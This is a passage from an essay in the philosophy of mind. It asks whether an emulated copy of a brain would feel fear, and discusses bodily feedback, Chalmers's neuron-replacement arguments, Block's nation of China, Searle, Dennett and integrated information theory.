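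Two simple equations show why the safe settings matter. Let *F* be the level of fear, *H* the extra activity of the heart, *S* how dangerous the surroundings seem to the brain, and *b* how strongly the heart affects the brain. A crude version of James's theory is

*F = bH*

in which danger matters only because it changes the body. A racing heart should then frighten a mouse anywhere. Suppose instead that the heart amplifies a judgement the brain has already made:

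*F = S(1 + bH)*

In a safe box *S* is 0, so the heart makes no difference. If *S* is 2 and *bH* is 1, the fear is 4, and without the heart's contribution it would be 2. The second equation fits the mice much better. It also fits Marañón's patients, some of whom felt a real emotion only when they already had something to be sad about.

James could fairly reply that Hsueh and colleagues changed only the heartbeat, and that real fear also involves the muscles, breathing and gut. But their experiment does refute the idea that a fast heart is enough for fear.

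The researchers then looked for the brain region involved and found that pacing increased activity in the back of the insula. When they silenced this area in six paced mice, all six finished the lever task despite the shocks, compared with one of six whose insula they left alone. Silencing part of the frontal cortex made no difference, and neither did silencing the insula in mice whose hearts beat naturally. This is fairly strong evidence that the insula carries the heart's influence on anxiety in mice, though the groups were small and the route from heart to insula is still unclear. The insula can't be the only source of feeling in people, because Damasio's patient without insulae still had feelings.

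### What a copy with no body would undergo

The weaker claim about the body therefore has good support. Nerves from the body end in the brainstem and spinal cord, and a simulation has to assign a value to each of these inputs. What a bodiless copy would feel depends partly on the values chosen. No value is neutral, since even a calm body sends signals with every heartbeat and breath.

The team could feed the copy a recording of the signals from the woman's body at rest, so that whatever it saw, its heart would seem steady and its muscles relaxed. This would be a more extreme version of autonomic failure, so its fear would most likely be muted. The copy might recoil inwardly from the snake and recover sooner than she would.

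Or the team could set every input to zero, which might be much worse. The brainstem monitors carbon dioxide in the blood, and a badly chosen value could make the copy feel that it was suffocating, even without lungs. In 1990, Banzett and colleagues temporarily paralysed healthy volunteers, put them on a ventilator and raised their carbon dioxide. The volunteers still felt desperate for air. Even with a safe value for carbon dioxide, a lack of signals from the rest of the body might cause pain, because people who lose a limb often feel pain where it used to be.

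The copy might also feel no emotion, as James's theory implies. The evidence from the patients makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because all of them still received some signals from their bodies. I would expect the copy to feel muted emotion if its bodily inputs were steady, and distress if they were missing.

### Giving the copy a simulated body

The simulation could include a body. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough of the right information to function, from a "convincing" one, which feels nearly or exactly like the original. They think an adequate body would be fairly easy to simulate. By 2008, an ordinary workstation could already run a model skeleton with 200 bones and more than 300 ways of moving. They conclude that the body is not a major bottleneck, although a new emulation might have to learn to use it.

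Mandelbaum doubts for other reasons that brain emulation will work, but in *Everything and More* he calls the need for a body a small roadblock at most. Anyone who could copy a whole brain could surely supply its inputs and outputs.

This is convincing as a comparison of difficulty. But most of the models Sandberg and Bostrom describe are of bones, muscles and skin, and the two mention hormones in only one sentence, about hunger. A simulated body could be good enough for walking but not for fear, which needs a heart that responds to adrenaline, glands that release cortisol at the right speed, and nerves that report these changes to the brainstem. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and other body-wide signals among those an embodied emulation must receive, but they say connecting brain models to bodies is not yet standard practice.

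The body would also have to suit this woman. Her brain has spent decades learning what her heart feels like at rest. If the team gave the copy a standard heart that ran 20 beats a minute faster, the copy might feel slightly anxious in unfamiliar places, and nobody would find the fault by looking at its brain. The team should therefore record her heart, breathing, hormones and response to ketamine while she is alive.

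With a good enough simulated body, the copy sees the snake, its simulated heart speeds up, and signals from the body return to the simulated brain. Adding a body is also a natural step for a functionalist. In *Emotions*, Arbib and Fellous (2004) look for a definition of emotion that doesn't depend on physical material, yet their diagram of the amygdala includes feedback from hormones and from the body's movements. Putnam, too, described pain as a state of the whole organism. The copying argument needs a small amendment to cover both the brain's parts and whatever parts of the body exchange signals with them.

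### Whether anything is at stake

Damasio and his colleague Kingson Man think closing the loop may not be enough. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they argued in 2019 that feelings arise from the need to survive. In their view, a robot that people keep supplied with electricity doesn't have to work to survive, so it has no use for feelings. They proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut in the "skin" would threaten what was inside and give the robot a reason to detect and repair the damage.

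*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) applies this objection to earlier simulations of homeostasis. The designers of those simulations told a program to keep a number within a range and labelled the number "homeostatic", but the program's own workings were unaffected if it failed.

Their alternative was a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, which in turn affected its ability to learn. Accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, which is how much it changes after each mistake, and accepting one from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals the network guessed which digit it was looking at and calculated the learning rate it would have if it accepted that digit. It then tested a version of itself with the new rate against one with the old rate on recent examples, and accepted the digit only if the new rate did better. A wrong guess could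 therefore make the network worse at learning, and so more likely to guess wrongly again.

When the researchers repeatedly swapped the names of the digits, this network kept improving, while the accuracy of one with a fixed learning rate fell almost to chance. When the names stayed the same, the fixed-rate network did slightly better. The results are evidence about learning in a changing world, and Man and colleagues don't claim that the network felt anything.

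The network is software, which helps the copying argument. Man and colleagues describe it as vulnerable and as having "skin in the game", although it has no body and the computer running it was not in danger. Their standard is whether the consequences of a system's actions affect the processes that choose its next action.

A simulated body could meet this standard or fail it. It would fail if the team gave the copy a health score that drops when the snake bites, and programmed its body to move in ways that keep the score high. Man and colleagues object to this kind of label. The body would meet the standard if venom weakened the simulated heart, less oxygen reached the simulated neurons, and the neurons began to fail. The copy would become confused and then stop thinking, because its mistake would have damaged the simulated brain that made it, as it would have in the garden.

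Damasio asks for more than this in the Nautilus interview. He says that a computer is not at risk of dying as long as it has electricity, whereas our bodies are born, grow, decline and die. But the simulated woman is the one who is supposed to be afraid, and she can stop while the computer keeps running.

Saving her state every night and restoring it after a bite might lower the stakes, but it probably wouldn't make her less afraid, particularly if she didn't know about it. People are frightened by harmless grass snakes and rubber snakes even though nothing is at stake, because their fear depends on what the brain takes the danger to be. So feeling can't require real stakes on each occasion. At most, it requires a brain that developed in a creature with something to lose, and the copy's brain comes from such a creature.

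A defender of Damasio could say that the need itself must be physical. The copy's simulated meals do nothing to keep the computer running, so the copy only appears to depend on them. A more detailed simulation wouldn't answer this objection, which has shifted from the missing body to whether anything simulated can be more than an imitation. The neuroscientist Anil Seth similarly suspects that consciousness depends on life itself.

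The team could instead put the copy in a robot that had to find its own electricity. Damasio allows that a vulnerable machine might become conscious, though not in the way we are. The robot would have something physical to lose, but a low battery feels nothing like a pounding heart, so the copy would have to learn what the new signals meant. It might be some time before snakes frightened it the way they frightened her.

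## Arguments that the copy would feel what the brain feels

Suppose the team gets everything right, so that the copy has the woman's slow chemistry as well as her wiring, and a simulated body whose heart races. When the snake slides out from under the bench, the copy enters the same emotional state she would, with the same causes and effects. According to premise 3, it also feels afraid. The only support given so far for premise 3 is functionalism, which a sceptic rejects.

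The philosopher David Chalmers tried to show, without assuming functionalism, that the copy would feel what the brain feels. His still influential argument starts with a living person, whose feelings nobody disputes, and replaces her brain a little at a time. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists gradual replacement as a consideration in favour of conscious software and a possible need for biological material as one against.

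### Replacing neurons one by one

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the dread in fear.) A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and the inputs, regardless of what the parts are made of. The description must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

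His own example is a spectator enjoying the bright colours at a basketball game, but the argument works equally well for fear. In the first version, the woman is alive in her garden, looking at the snake, and surgeons have replaced one of her neurons with a silicon chip that receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did. In the next, they have replaced two neighbouring neurons, and the two chips communicate digitally. In the last, her whole brain is silicon. In every version she jumps back and says that she is terrified.

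| Step | How someone could deny it |
|---|---|
| 1. Assume that a silicon brain with her functional organisation would feel nothing. | This is the assumption the argument tries to refute |
| 2. Surgeons could turn her brain into that one neuron by neuron, with the same functional organisation at every stage. | No artificial part can do everything a neuron does |
| 3. Along the way, her feeling of fear must either vanish at a single replacement or fade. | At some stages there may be no fact about whether she feels anything |
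| 4. It would not vanish at a single replacement. | Perhaps it would |
| 5. If it faded, then at some stage she would feel only a faint unease but sincerely believe she was terrified. | She might know the truth but be unable to say it |
| 6. A conscious, rational person who is paying attention is not that wrong about her own feelings. | People can make large mistakes about what they feel |
| 7. So her fear would neither vanish nor fade, and the silicon brain would feel it too. | Only by denying an earlier step |

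*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which criticises the argument, presents a simpler version in which replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference to consciousness, so replacing them all makes none. That version is as suspect as the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. Chalmers explicitly rejects this reading. He allows that small changes could add up, and objects only to what the woman would be like partway through the replacement.

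### Sudden loss and slow fading

If her fear vanished when a single neuron was replaced, surgeons could turn it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and the known fundamental laws of nature contain no such jumps.

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez to make a sudden loss less mysterious. Let *H* be how vivid an experience is, and *L* a number that falls as fewer neurons are active:

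*dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵*

When *L* is 0, vividness can stay at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, the stable level drops to about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, no level above zero is stable, and the experience collapses. A tiny change could therefore end an experience that was still fairly vivid. But as Mogensen points out, Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness follows this equation. Even if it did, vividness would pass through every lower value on its way to zero, which is a kind of fading rather than a jump, though we can't say how quickly it would happen without further assumptions.

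His own suggestion is more promising. He imagines writing a sentence about somebody's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow until there is no sentence left. The woman's terror might similarly stay at full strength as the brain activity carrying it thinned out, then disappear.

Slow fading would instead make the half-replaced woman wrong about her own feelings. People's feelings also fade as they fall asleep, but their behaviour and beliefs change too, so a drowsy person doesn't insist that she is wide awake. The woman would still describe her terror in detail and believe what she said. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) adds that people can usually tell whether they acted on a conscious feeling or on a hunch. She would say she had left the garden because of overwhelming dread, when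 she had felt hardly any.

John Searle imagined that a person in her position would notice the loss and be horrified to hear her own voice denying it. Chalmers replies that horror is a new mental state, and her brain activity has not changed in a way that would produce one. His reply seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works.

### A switch for fear

In Chalmers's second argument, surgeons can switch part of the woman's brain between neurons and silicon. If replacing her brain a tenth at a time would take her from terror to feeling nothing, at least one of the ten steps must make a difference large enough to notice. The surgeons build the silicon circuit for that step and install it as a backup beside the neurons it matches. A switch connects either the circuit or the neurons to the rest of her brain.

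When they flip the switch, the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before. She goes on staring at the snake and saying how frightened she is. If the silicon circuit can't support the feeling, her terror drops and returns as the switch goes back and forth, and she never notices. Chalmers calls this extremely implausible. Critics can deny that such a circuit is possible, as in step 2, or deny that she would have to notice.

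Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, takes the second option. He argues that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same, it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience. This is a strong reply, because the surgeons in the thought experiment designed the circuit so that nothing downstream would differ, which explains why she would miss the change. In 1995 Chalmers thought the switching argument was the stronger of his two, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading argument.

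Chalmers also worries that if feelings depend on the material as well as the function, ours may be changing all the time without our knowledge, because the molecules in our neurons are constantly replaced. Someone who thinks feelings require living cells can reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a living cell, while a chip that replaces it is not.

Chalmers admits that the switch doesn't directly cover differences in speed, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than a brain can't trade places with part of one. This matters in practice because human-scale simulations have run at a small fraction of natural speed. He would repeat the experiment on a slowed-down version of the original, and thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what someone felt.

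### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

A replacement chip in the woman's hypothalamus would have to do more than pass on electrical pulses. It might also need to respond to vasopressin, release peptides that drift to distant cells, and change its behaviour when she took ketamine. Nobody knows how to build such a chip, and it may not fit in the brain.

Chalmers gives two answers to the objection that silicon might be unable to replace neurons. A technical obstacle, such as a lack of space, does not affect his principle. If silicon could never match a neuron's function, no silicon brain would have the original brain's functional organisation. This would not refute the principle, which covers only systems that share that organisation.

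The second answer defends the principle but not the copying argument, which requires an actual copy with the brain's functions. Mogensen notes that the principle is compatible with a view he associates with Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, that nothing made without neurons and similar cells could have a brain's functional organisation. If that view is right, "anything that works like her brain feels what she feels" could be true without implying anything about software.

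*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) separates three things people might mean when they complain that arguments like this one pay too much attention to neurons firing. The first is that the brain's chemistry itself matters, so no program would be conscious. This is a reason to reject Chalmers's conclusion, but anyone who holds it still has to explain what happens to the woman in the middle. The second is that the brain's computation is too complex for a digital computer to carry out in a practical time, which denies step 2. The third is only that a conscious program would need to include more than firing, which is advice to the team about which rules to copy.

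### Being wrong about your own fear

Some people are very wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, which follows damage to the brain's visual areas, patients are blind but insist they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients aren't reasoning normally, whereas the half-replaced woman thinks as clearly as before. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question. She is badly wrong about her own feelings, which sounds like a fault in her introspection. Chalmers can call it healthy only by assuming that anything that functions normally is healthy.

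Emotions may also be a harder case for Chalmers than colours. People rarely mistake bright red for pale pink, but an angry man can bang the table and shout that he is not angry. Such mistakes usually leave signs, though. The man may be too proud to admit his anger or too busy arguing to notice it, but other people can tell. The half-replaced woman shows no such sign, and her mistake is huge, since she takes slight unease for terror. Ordinary self-deception makes step 6 less certain but is far from refuting it.

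A sceptic has a simpler reason to doubt it. He already distrusts the fully silicon woman when she says she is afraid. The half-replaced woman says so for the same functional reasons, so he sees no reason to trust her more. Chalmers can answer that the half-replaced woman is still conscious, and that conscious people are generally right about what they feel. But that generalisation comes from people with ordinary brains, and it may not hold for someone whose brain is half silicon.

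Mogensen tries to resist the argument without denying step 6. Suppose someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze statue of anybody else. If fear is a pattern of brain activity, and it is vague how much living tissue "brain activity" requires, the same could be true of the woman's terror. It would become indeterminate whether she had the full terror or no experience at all, but the terror would never turn into mild unease. So at no stage would she be definitely conscious and wrong about her fear.

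The surgeons could try to get around this by replacing only the circuits for fear. Her sight, hearing and sense of the ground under her feet would still depend on living tissue. She would apparently be conscious and feel no fear, yet be convinced she was afraid. Mogensen answers that each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to the whole, so the surgeons can't remove the fear and leave the rest. This view, called holism, is controversial, but Chalmers himself accepts a version of it. Many who reject holism think activity in one region can be conscious by itself, even when the person can't report it. If they are right, step 6 would be doubtful even without holism.

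The choice is awkward for followers of Panksepp. If the ancient fear circuits generate raw fear themselves, replacing only those circuits should remove it. Followers who think the circuits must be living tissue can't easily use Mogensen's reply, and would have to say the woman is wrong about her own terror. They might not mind much, since they already have to allow that someone who glimpses a hidden picture of a snake can feel fear without reporting it.

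Mogensen's reply makes it possible to reject Chalmers's conclusion without accepting anything absurd, but it gives no reason to think that fear requires living tissue. Chalmers claims only that his opponents' position is harder to defend than they might have expected, not that he has proved it wrong.

### The nation of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined replacing a brain with a billion people in China, each given a two-way radio and one simple task. Satellites display the current state of the whole system. When a certain state and input occur together, the person responsible for that combination sends an output to an artificial body and changes the display. For an hour, the population and the body do what your brain and body would have done. Block thought there was at least some doubt that the system as a whole would feel anything, as distinct from the people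 in it. If it wouldn't, functional organisation isn't enough for feeling. Block called this the absent qualia argument.

He rejected the objection that the system would be too slow to have a mind. He argued that we might meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could follow their conversations only in time-lapse films, and that they might need slow-motion films to make any sense of us.

*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) describes a reply by Patricia and Paul Churchland, who calculated that the Chinese nation system would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, because each person handles one combination of input and state for the entire mind. If each person played one neuron instead, the system would need only 86 billion people, around ten times the world's population. It would also be much closer to Chalmers's idea of functional organisation, because it would have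 separate parts that affect one another, not just one state on a display.

Chalmers thinks his principle applies even to that system. Surgeons could replace the woman's neurons with tiny people instead of chips, and the argument about the middle stages would be the same. He adds that it is no less surprising that a mass of neurons feels anything. Block had anticipated this comparison, and answered that we know brains can have feelings because we have both, but we have no such knowledge about a nation with radios.

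That is a good reason to be less sure about the nation, but a weak reason to think it feels nothing. Our intuitions also seem to depend on appearances. The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) describes Harry, a computer with limbs and good make-up whose internal organisation is like ours. Some philosophers readily grant that Harry has beliefs, but find it harder to grant him desires, and harder still hopes or embarrassment. Few people would grant the nation of China even that much, although it could have the same organisation as Harry.

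Block was also objecting to a looser kind of copy than the woman's. His billion people only had to match the causes and effects that common sense assigns to mental states. He accepted that if a copy matched a full scientific psychology, we would have an independent reason to think it had many mental states, though he still doubted that it would share our feelings.

Block even accepted one gradual replacement. In another of his stories, tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons and protons, and build ordinary-looking matter out of them. Colonists eat food made from this matter until their bodies consist mostly of spaceships. Block thought the colonists would feel pain as before, because their synaptic chemistry would still work the same way. A program has no synapses, only numbers that change as the chemistry would. Block and Chalmers agree that some replacements would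 preserve feeling, but disagree about how large the replaced parts can be.

### From chips to a program

Chalmers's main thought experiment ends with a separate chip in place of every neuron in a real woman's head. The copy in the simulated garden, by contrast, is a program on a conventional computer, where a limited number of processors update billions of simulated neurons in turn.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, closes part of this gap. In his version, tiny devices send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which calculates what the neuron would have done and sends back the result. Once two connected neurons are both on the computer, the signals between them can stay there. By the end, the computer runs the whole brain, and the remaining devices only connect it to the body. The team could then replace the body and the garden with simulations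 that supplied the same signals.

Chalmers extends the argument with a thought experiment in which tiny people do the jobs of neurons. They gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. He argues that if the system keeps its causal organisation, it also keeps its experiences, though the person doing the work doesn't share them.

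That "if" is probably the best part of the argument to challenge. A living neuron acts directly on its neighbours, but in the program, one stored number affects another only when a processor reads the first and overwrites the second. You could see this as the same pattern of cause and effect working through an intermediary, or as a detailed record of a pattern that no longer exists. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to physical feedback inside a system, implies that the woman's feelings would fade as her neurons moved to the computer. Its supporters have to accept that she would be wrong about her fear during the move, or find another way to avoid that conclusion, such as Mogensen's.

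The team made its copy by scanning a dead brain, not by gradually replacing a living one. This difference doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, which depends on the finished system and not on how it was made. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) makes a similar point about whether the copy would be the same person. Gradual replacement can be sped up until it is instantaneous, and it would be odd if the speed mattered when the results were physically identical.

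### What the copy's word is worth

After the snake has gone, the copy says, "I was terrified." For a functionalist, this is strong evidence that it felt fear. When the woman herself says it, we believe her partly because her fear led her to say it. The copy's words have the same kind of cause, since its emotional state affected its simulated memory and speech areas, and nobody programmed the sentence. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) reports that Marvin Minsky asked why anyone should think such a simulation was lying.

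But the copy could be mistaken without lying. The same paper points out that Minsky's argument leaves out the possibility that experiences accompany the brain's electrical signals but are physically distinct from them. The signals could then produce the same words in a system that had no experiences. This view also raises a problem about the woman, because her feelings would not be what made her say she was afraid.

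Block gives another reason for caution. His imitation people scream and wince, but the best explanation is that somebody designed them to react as we do. This explanation fits the woman's copy less well, because the team copied her neurons and didn't design the screams themselves. Still, an accurate copy of those neurons would scream whether or not it felt anything.

The sceptic's complaint is easy to express as a formula. The odds that the copy feels fear, after it has spoken, are

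*odds after = odds before × P(words | feeling) / P(words | no feeling)*

Here *P(words | feeling)* is the probability that the copy would say it was terrified if it felt fear. An accurate copy would say this whether or not it felt fear, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

The copy's words can still be evidence of whether it is accurate. Suppose we thought there was a 50 percent chance that the team had reproduced the woman's fear as an emotional state, and that a successful copy would always give a convincing account of the fear, while a failed copy would do so one time in ten. After hearing such an account, we should be about 91 percent confident that the copy has the state. Suppose we also gave premise 3 a 60 percent chance of being true, and assumed that the copy would feel nothing if either the copying had failed or the premise was false. Our confidence that it felt afraid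 would then rise from 30 to about 55 percent. Further talking could not raise it above 60 percent, our confidence in premise 3. The functionalist and the sceptic can accept this reasoning and still disagree about how likely premise 3 is.

We would learn more from a denial. If the copy said, "I can see it's a snake, but I don't feel anything," when the woman would have said she was frightened, the team would know it had made a mistake.

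Asking the copy for its opinion about consciousness would be less useful. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, one respondent observed that a faithful copy of someone enthusiastic about brain emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. A copy of someone with philosophical doubts about emulation would probably be upset to learn what it was.

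Shanahan imagines secretly turning a supporter of integrated information theory into a digital twin, then showing the twin what is in its head. The twin could refuse to believe the evidence, decide that it isn't conscious, or give up the theory. Shanahan expects it to give up the theory, because whatever makes the original certain of being conscious makes the twin equally certain. The original could say that the twin is wrong, but he reached his own certainty in the same way, without measuring the feedback in his brain.

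Anyone who dismisses the copy's reports of emotion while relying on their own faces a serious difficulty. A sceptic can answer that he has the feeling itself as well as the words. The copy would give exactly the same answer, so the answer is useless for persuading anyone else, though this doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong.

Shanahan also proposes a bet in which doctors switch you to a digital brain, torture you, erase the memory and switch you back, and you receive $10,000. If a digital brain feels nothing, you would gain the money without suffering, but he doubts that anyone would accept. He is probably right, though people could refuse without believing that the digital brain would suffer, because even a one in ten chance of feeling the torture is a good reason to turn down $10,000.

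We rarely face this problem when we judge whether other people are afraid, because they have both our kind of organisation and our kind of brain. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, considers creatures that share our organisation, at least as common sense describes it, but not our physical make-up. He argues that we could know every fact about how such a creature functions and still not know whether it is conscious. The woman's copy shares far more of her organisation than these creatures share of ours, but it has that organisation without her kind of brain, and in the people we know the two have always gone together.

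### A law, not a definition

If Chalmers's argument works, it establishes a law of nature connecting functional organisation to experience. He gives two reasons why it doesn't show that feeling afraid simply is having a state with the right causes and effects. First, we can make sense of the woman's fear fading unnoticed, even if it would never happen. Second, the argument starts from the fact that she feels afraid, which we know from experience and could not have worked out from a description of her neurons.

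People can therefore accept the conclusion whether or not they think feelings are something over and above the physical brain. A dualist could accept that the copy feels fear in our world but hold that an identical copy would feel nothing under different laws of nature. That possibility doesn't affect the team's copy, because the team is building it in our world.

The argument also covers fewer machines than functionalism does, because it starts from someone who already feels afraid. It gives some reason to think that an accurate copy of the woman would share her terror, whichever of her brain's circuits produced it. But it gives no reason to think that a robot would feel terror if it were organised differently and merely behaved as if it were frightened, because the surgeons could never turn her into that robot without changing how her brain works.

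## Arguments that a simulation would feel nothing

Most people who think the copied woman would feel nothing still accept that she could jump back from the snake and say she was terrified. They reject premise 3, the step from having the functions of fear to feeling it. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons makes their position harder to defend, but they can try to identify something a brain has that a simulation lacks.

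### Storms and water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. He would match the symbols by shape and pass out answers that a native speaker might give, without understanding any of them. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Some critics suggested that the program could copy a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. In reply, Searle replaced the rulebook with a system of water pipes. Each connection stands for a synapse, and a man opens and closes valves until the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese, although the water followed the pattern of the speaker's neurons.

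Applied to fear, his argument is roughly this:

1. A simulation copies the formal pattern of a process but not its causal powers. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet.
2. A brain produces feelings through its causal powers.
3. So a simulated brain produces no feelings, unless the computer happens to have the same powers.

Searle allowed that a machine not made of neurons might have feelings, if its material could do what neurons do.

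The best reply is that the first premise is true of storms but not of everything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* asks whether a simulated calculator really adds numbers. It does, since entering 5 + 7 gives you the actual sum, 12. The simulated calculator has no weight or battery, but addition doesn't depend on those.

Fear as an emotional state seems more like addition than rain, because its causes and effects define it. The copy's simulated heart pumps no real blood, but it races when she sees the snake and makes her more alert, which is the role a racing heart plays in fear. The comparison doesn't show whether she feels afraid. Seth (2025), who is sceptical about conscious software, notes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a simulation is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for that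 thing. Computation is enough for calculating but not for rain or digestion, and whether it is enough for consciousness is disputed.

Some people reply that simulated rain would feel wet to someone inside the simulation. As Seth points out, this reply assumes that a simulated person can feel things, so it can't show that she can.

Searle's water-pipe example is no more decisive. As with Block's nation of China, the question is whether the whole system feels anything, not just the man at the valves, and we may doubt that it does only because it looks so little like a person. The pipes also have causal powers of their own, since water in one affects what happens in the next, though partly through the man. If the pipes still lack the causal power needed for feeling, a defender of Searle has to say what that power is, which Searle never did in any detail. Later critics of simulated consciousness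 have tried to be more specific.

### Dennett on pain

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978) that our idea of pain prevents us from building a machine that feels it. Engineers would need an account of pain that fits everything people take to be obvious about it, but Dennett thought some of these beliefs contradict each other. If so, no account can fit them all, and no machine can satisfy such an account.

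We tend to believe that pain is awful by its nature and that people can't be wrong about whether they are in pain. But some patients given morphine say that they still have the pain and no longer mind it. The two beliefs can't both be true, because if these patients are right about being in pain, pain isn't always awful.

"Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain," by Daniel Dennett, argues that the ordinary idea of pain has contradictory requirements, which no computer could meet. No human brain could meet them either, so the argument rules out pain in people just as firmly and isn't much of an argument against machines in particular. Dennett expected scientists to replace the ordinary idea with a better one, and thought that a robot could then be built to fit it. He added that thoughtful people would not kick such a robot.

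The argument applies less well to fear, because our ordinary idea of fear is looser. Someone who has just avoided a car crash may say that she didn't realise how frightened she was until she sat down, and people pay to be frightened by films. So we don't seem to think that we always know about our fear, or that it is always awful. LeDoux and Adolphs's disagreement shows that the word is ambiguous, but we can solve that by using two terms.

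The narrower idea of *feeling* afraid is more like the idea of pain. It is hard to accept that someone could feel terrified without knowing it or without minding. Yet volunteers on ketamine knew that air was hitting their eyes but mostly stopped minding, a little like the morphine patients. If our beliefs about such feelings conflict, that is also a problem for Chalmers, whose argument relies on the belief that a rational, attentive person can't be badly wrong about what she feels. Dennett's argument is therefore a better reason to distrust confident intuitions on both sides than to think that the copy feels nothing.

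### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is much more specific about what a simulation lacks. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, who set out version 4.0 of the theory, start from properties they think every experience has, such as being unified and definite. They infer from these what a physical system must be like to have experiences.

The main requirement is that the system's parts affect one another in a way that doesn't reduce to what they do separately. To measure this, a researcher works out how the present state of a set of physical units, such as neurons or logic gates, limits what they could have been doing a moment ago and what they can do next. She then looks for the way of dividing the system that changes these limits least. The size of that change is the system's integrated information, written *φ*.

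Two gates that keep copying each other's last state have some integrated information (*φ*), because any cut between them loses something. In a one-way chain of gates, *φ* is zero because later gates never affect earlier ones, so a cut that blocks only backward effects changes nothing. If several overlapping groups of units have some integrated information, only the group with the most is conscious. This rule, called exclusion, also picks out a single scale of space and time.

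The argument against the woman's copy then goes as follows:

1. What a system experiences depends entirely on the structure of physical causes and effects within it.
2. In a conventional computer, this structure is fragmented, and it is much the same whatever program is running.
3. So a conventional computer running a perfect copy of her brain would experience almost nothing, and nothing like her fear.

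In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues tested the second step on a very small case. They compared a simple circuit with a basic computer programmed to simulate it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes their example. The circuit's four logic gates, P, Q, R and S, form a single system in the theory's sense. The computer has 117 gates and does everything the four gates do.

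As a whole, though, the computer has a *φ* of zero. It breaks up into small groups of gates, each with a trivial structure unrelated to the four gates. Those structures would be the same whichever circuit the computer was simulating. *Only what exists can cause* calls the computer an aggregate of "dust". If the theory is right about larger machines too, the computer in the team's basement would have much the same scraps of experience whether it was simulating a terrified woman or running accounting software.

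Researchers could get a result for 117 gates because a single harmless cut is enough to show that *φ* is zero. For a large system with some integration, *φ* usually can't be calculated exactly. Even counting only cuts into two groups, four gates allow 7 and 117 gates allow about 8 × 10^34. So nobody has calculated *φ* for a real computer, let alone a brain. In *Consciousness* (2014), an early version of an article, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch say only that they "suspect" a computer would break down into many tiny systems, partly because each component connects to so few others. They state the conclusion more firmly in the published article (Tononi and Koch 2015).

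They also compare it to a simulated star, which is a better comparison than the rainstorm. A simulated star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, because that takes mass and the simulation adds none. In their view, consciousness similarly takes real causal structure, which a program only describes. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) puts this in terms of a physical system's power to affect itself, which a simulation on a conventional computer doesn't reproduce.

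### What different hardware would change

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that, under integrated information theory, a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Neuromorphic hardware, which uses physical circuits that behave somewhat like neurons, might be one way to build it. Cerullo (2015), who criticises the theory in *The Problem with Phi*, reports that Tononi and Koch expect a neuromorphic device with the brain's connections and dynamics to be conscious, and an equally capable emulation on a conventional computer not to be.

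Suppose the team runs the copy on both kinds of machine. In both simulated gardens, she jumps back and says, in the same words, that she is terrified. According to the theory, she feels terror on one machine and nothing on the other.

Not every neuromorphic chip would be enough, however. In many existing chips, one circuit updates many model neurons in turn, so the neurons don't act on each other directly. The team would need something closer to one circuit per neuron, with physical counterparts for the slow chemistry. That would be much harder to build than software, and correcting a mistake might require replacing the chip.

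*AI and Consciousness* notes that the theory also implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious, and that engineers could design others with as much consciousness as they liked.

### Criticisms of the theory

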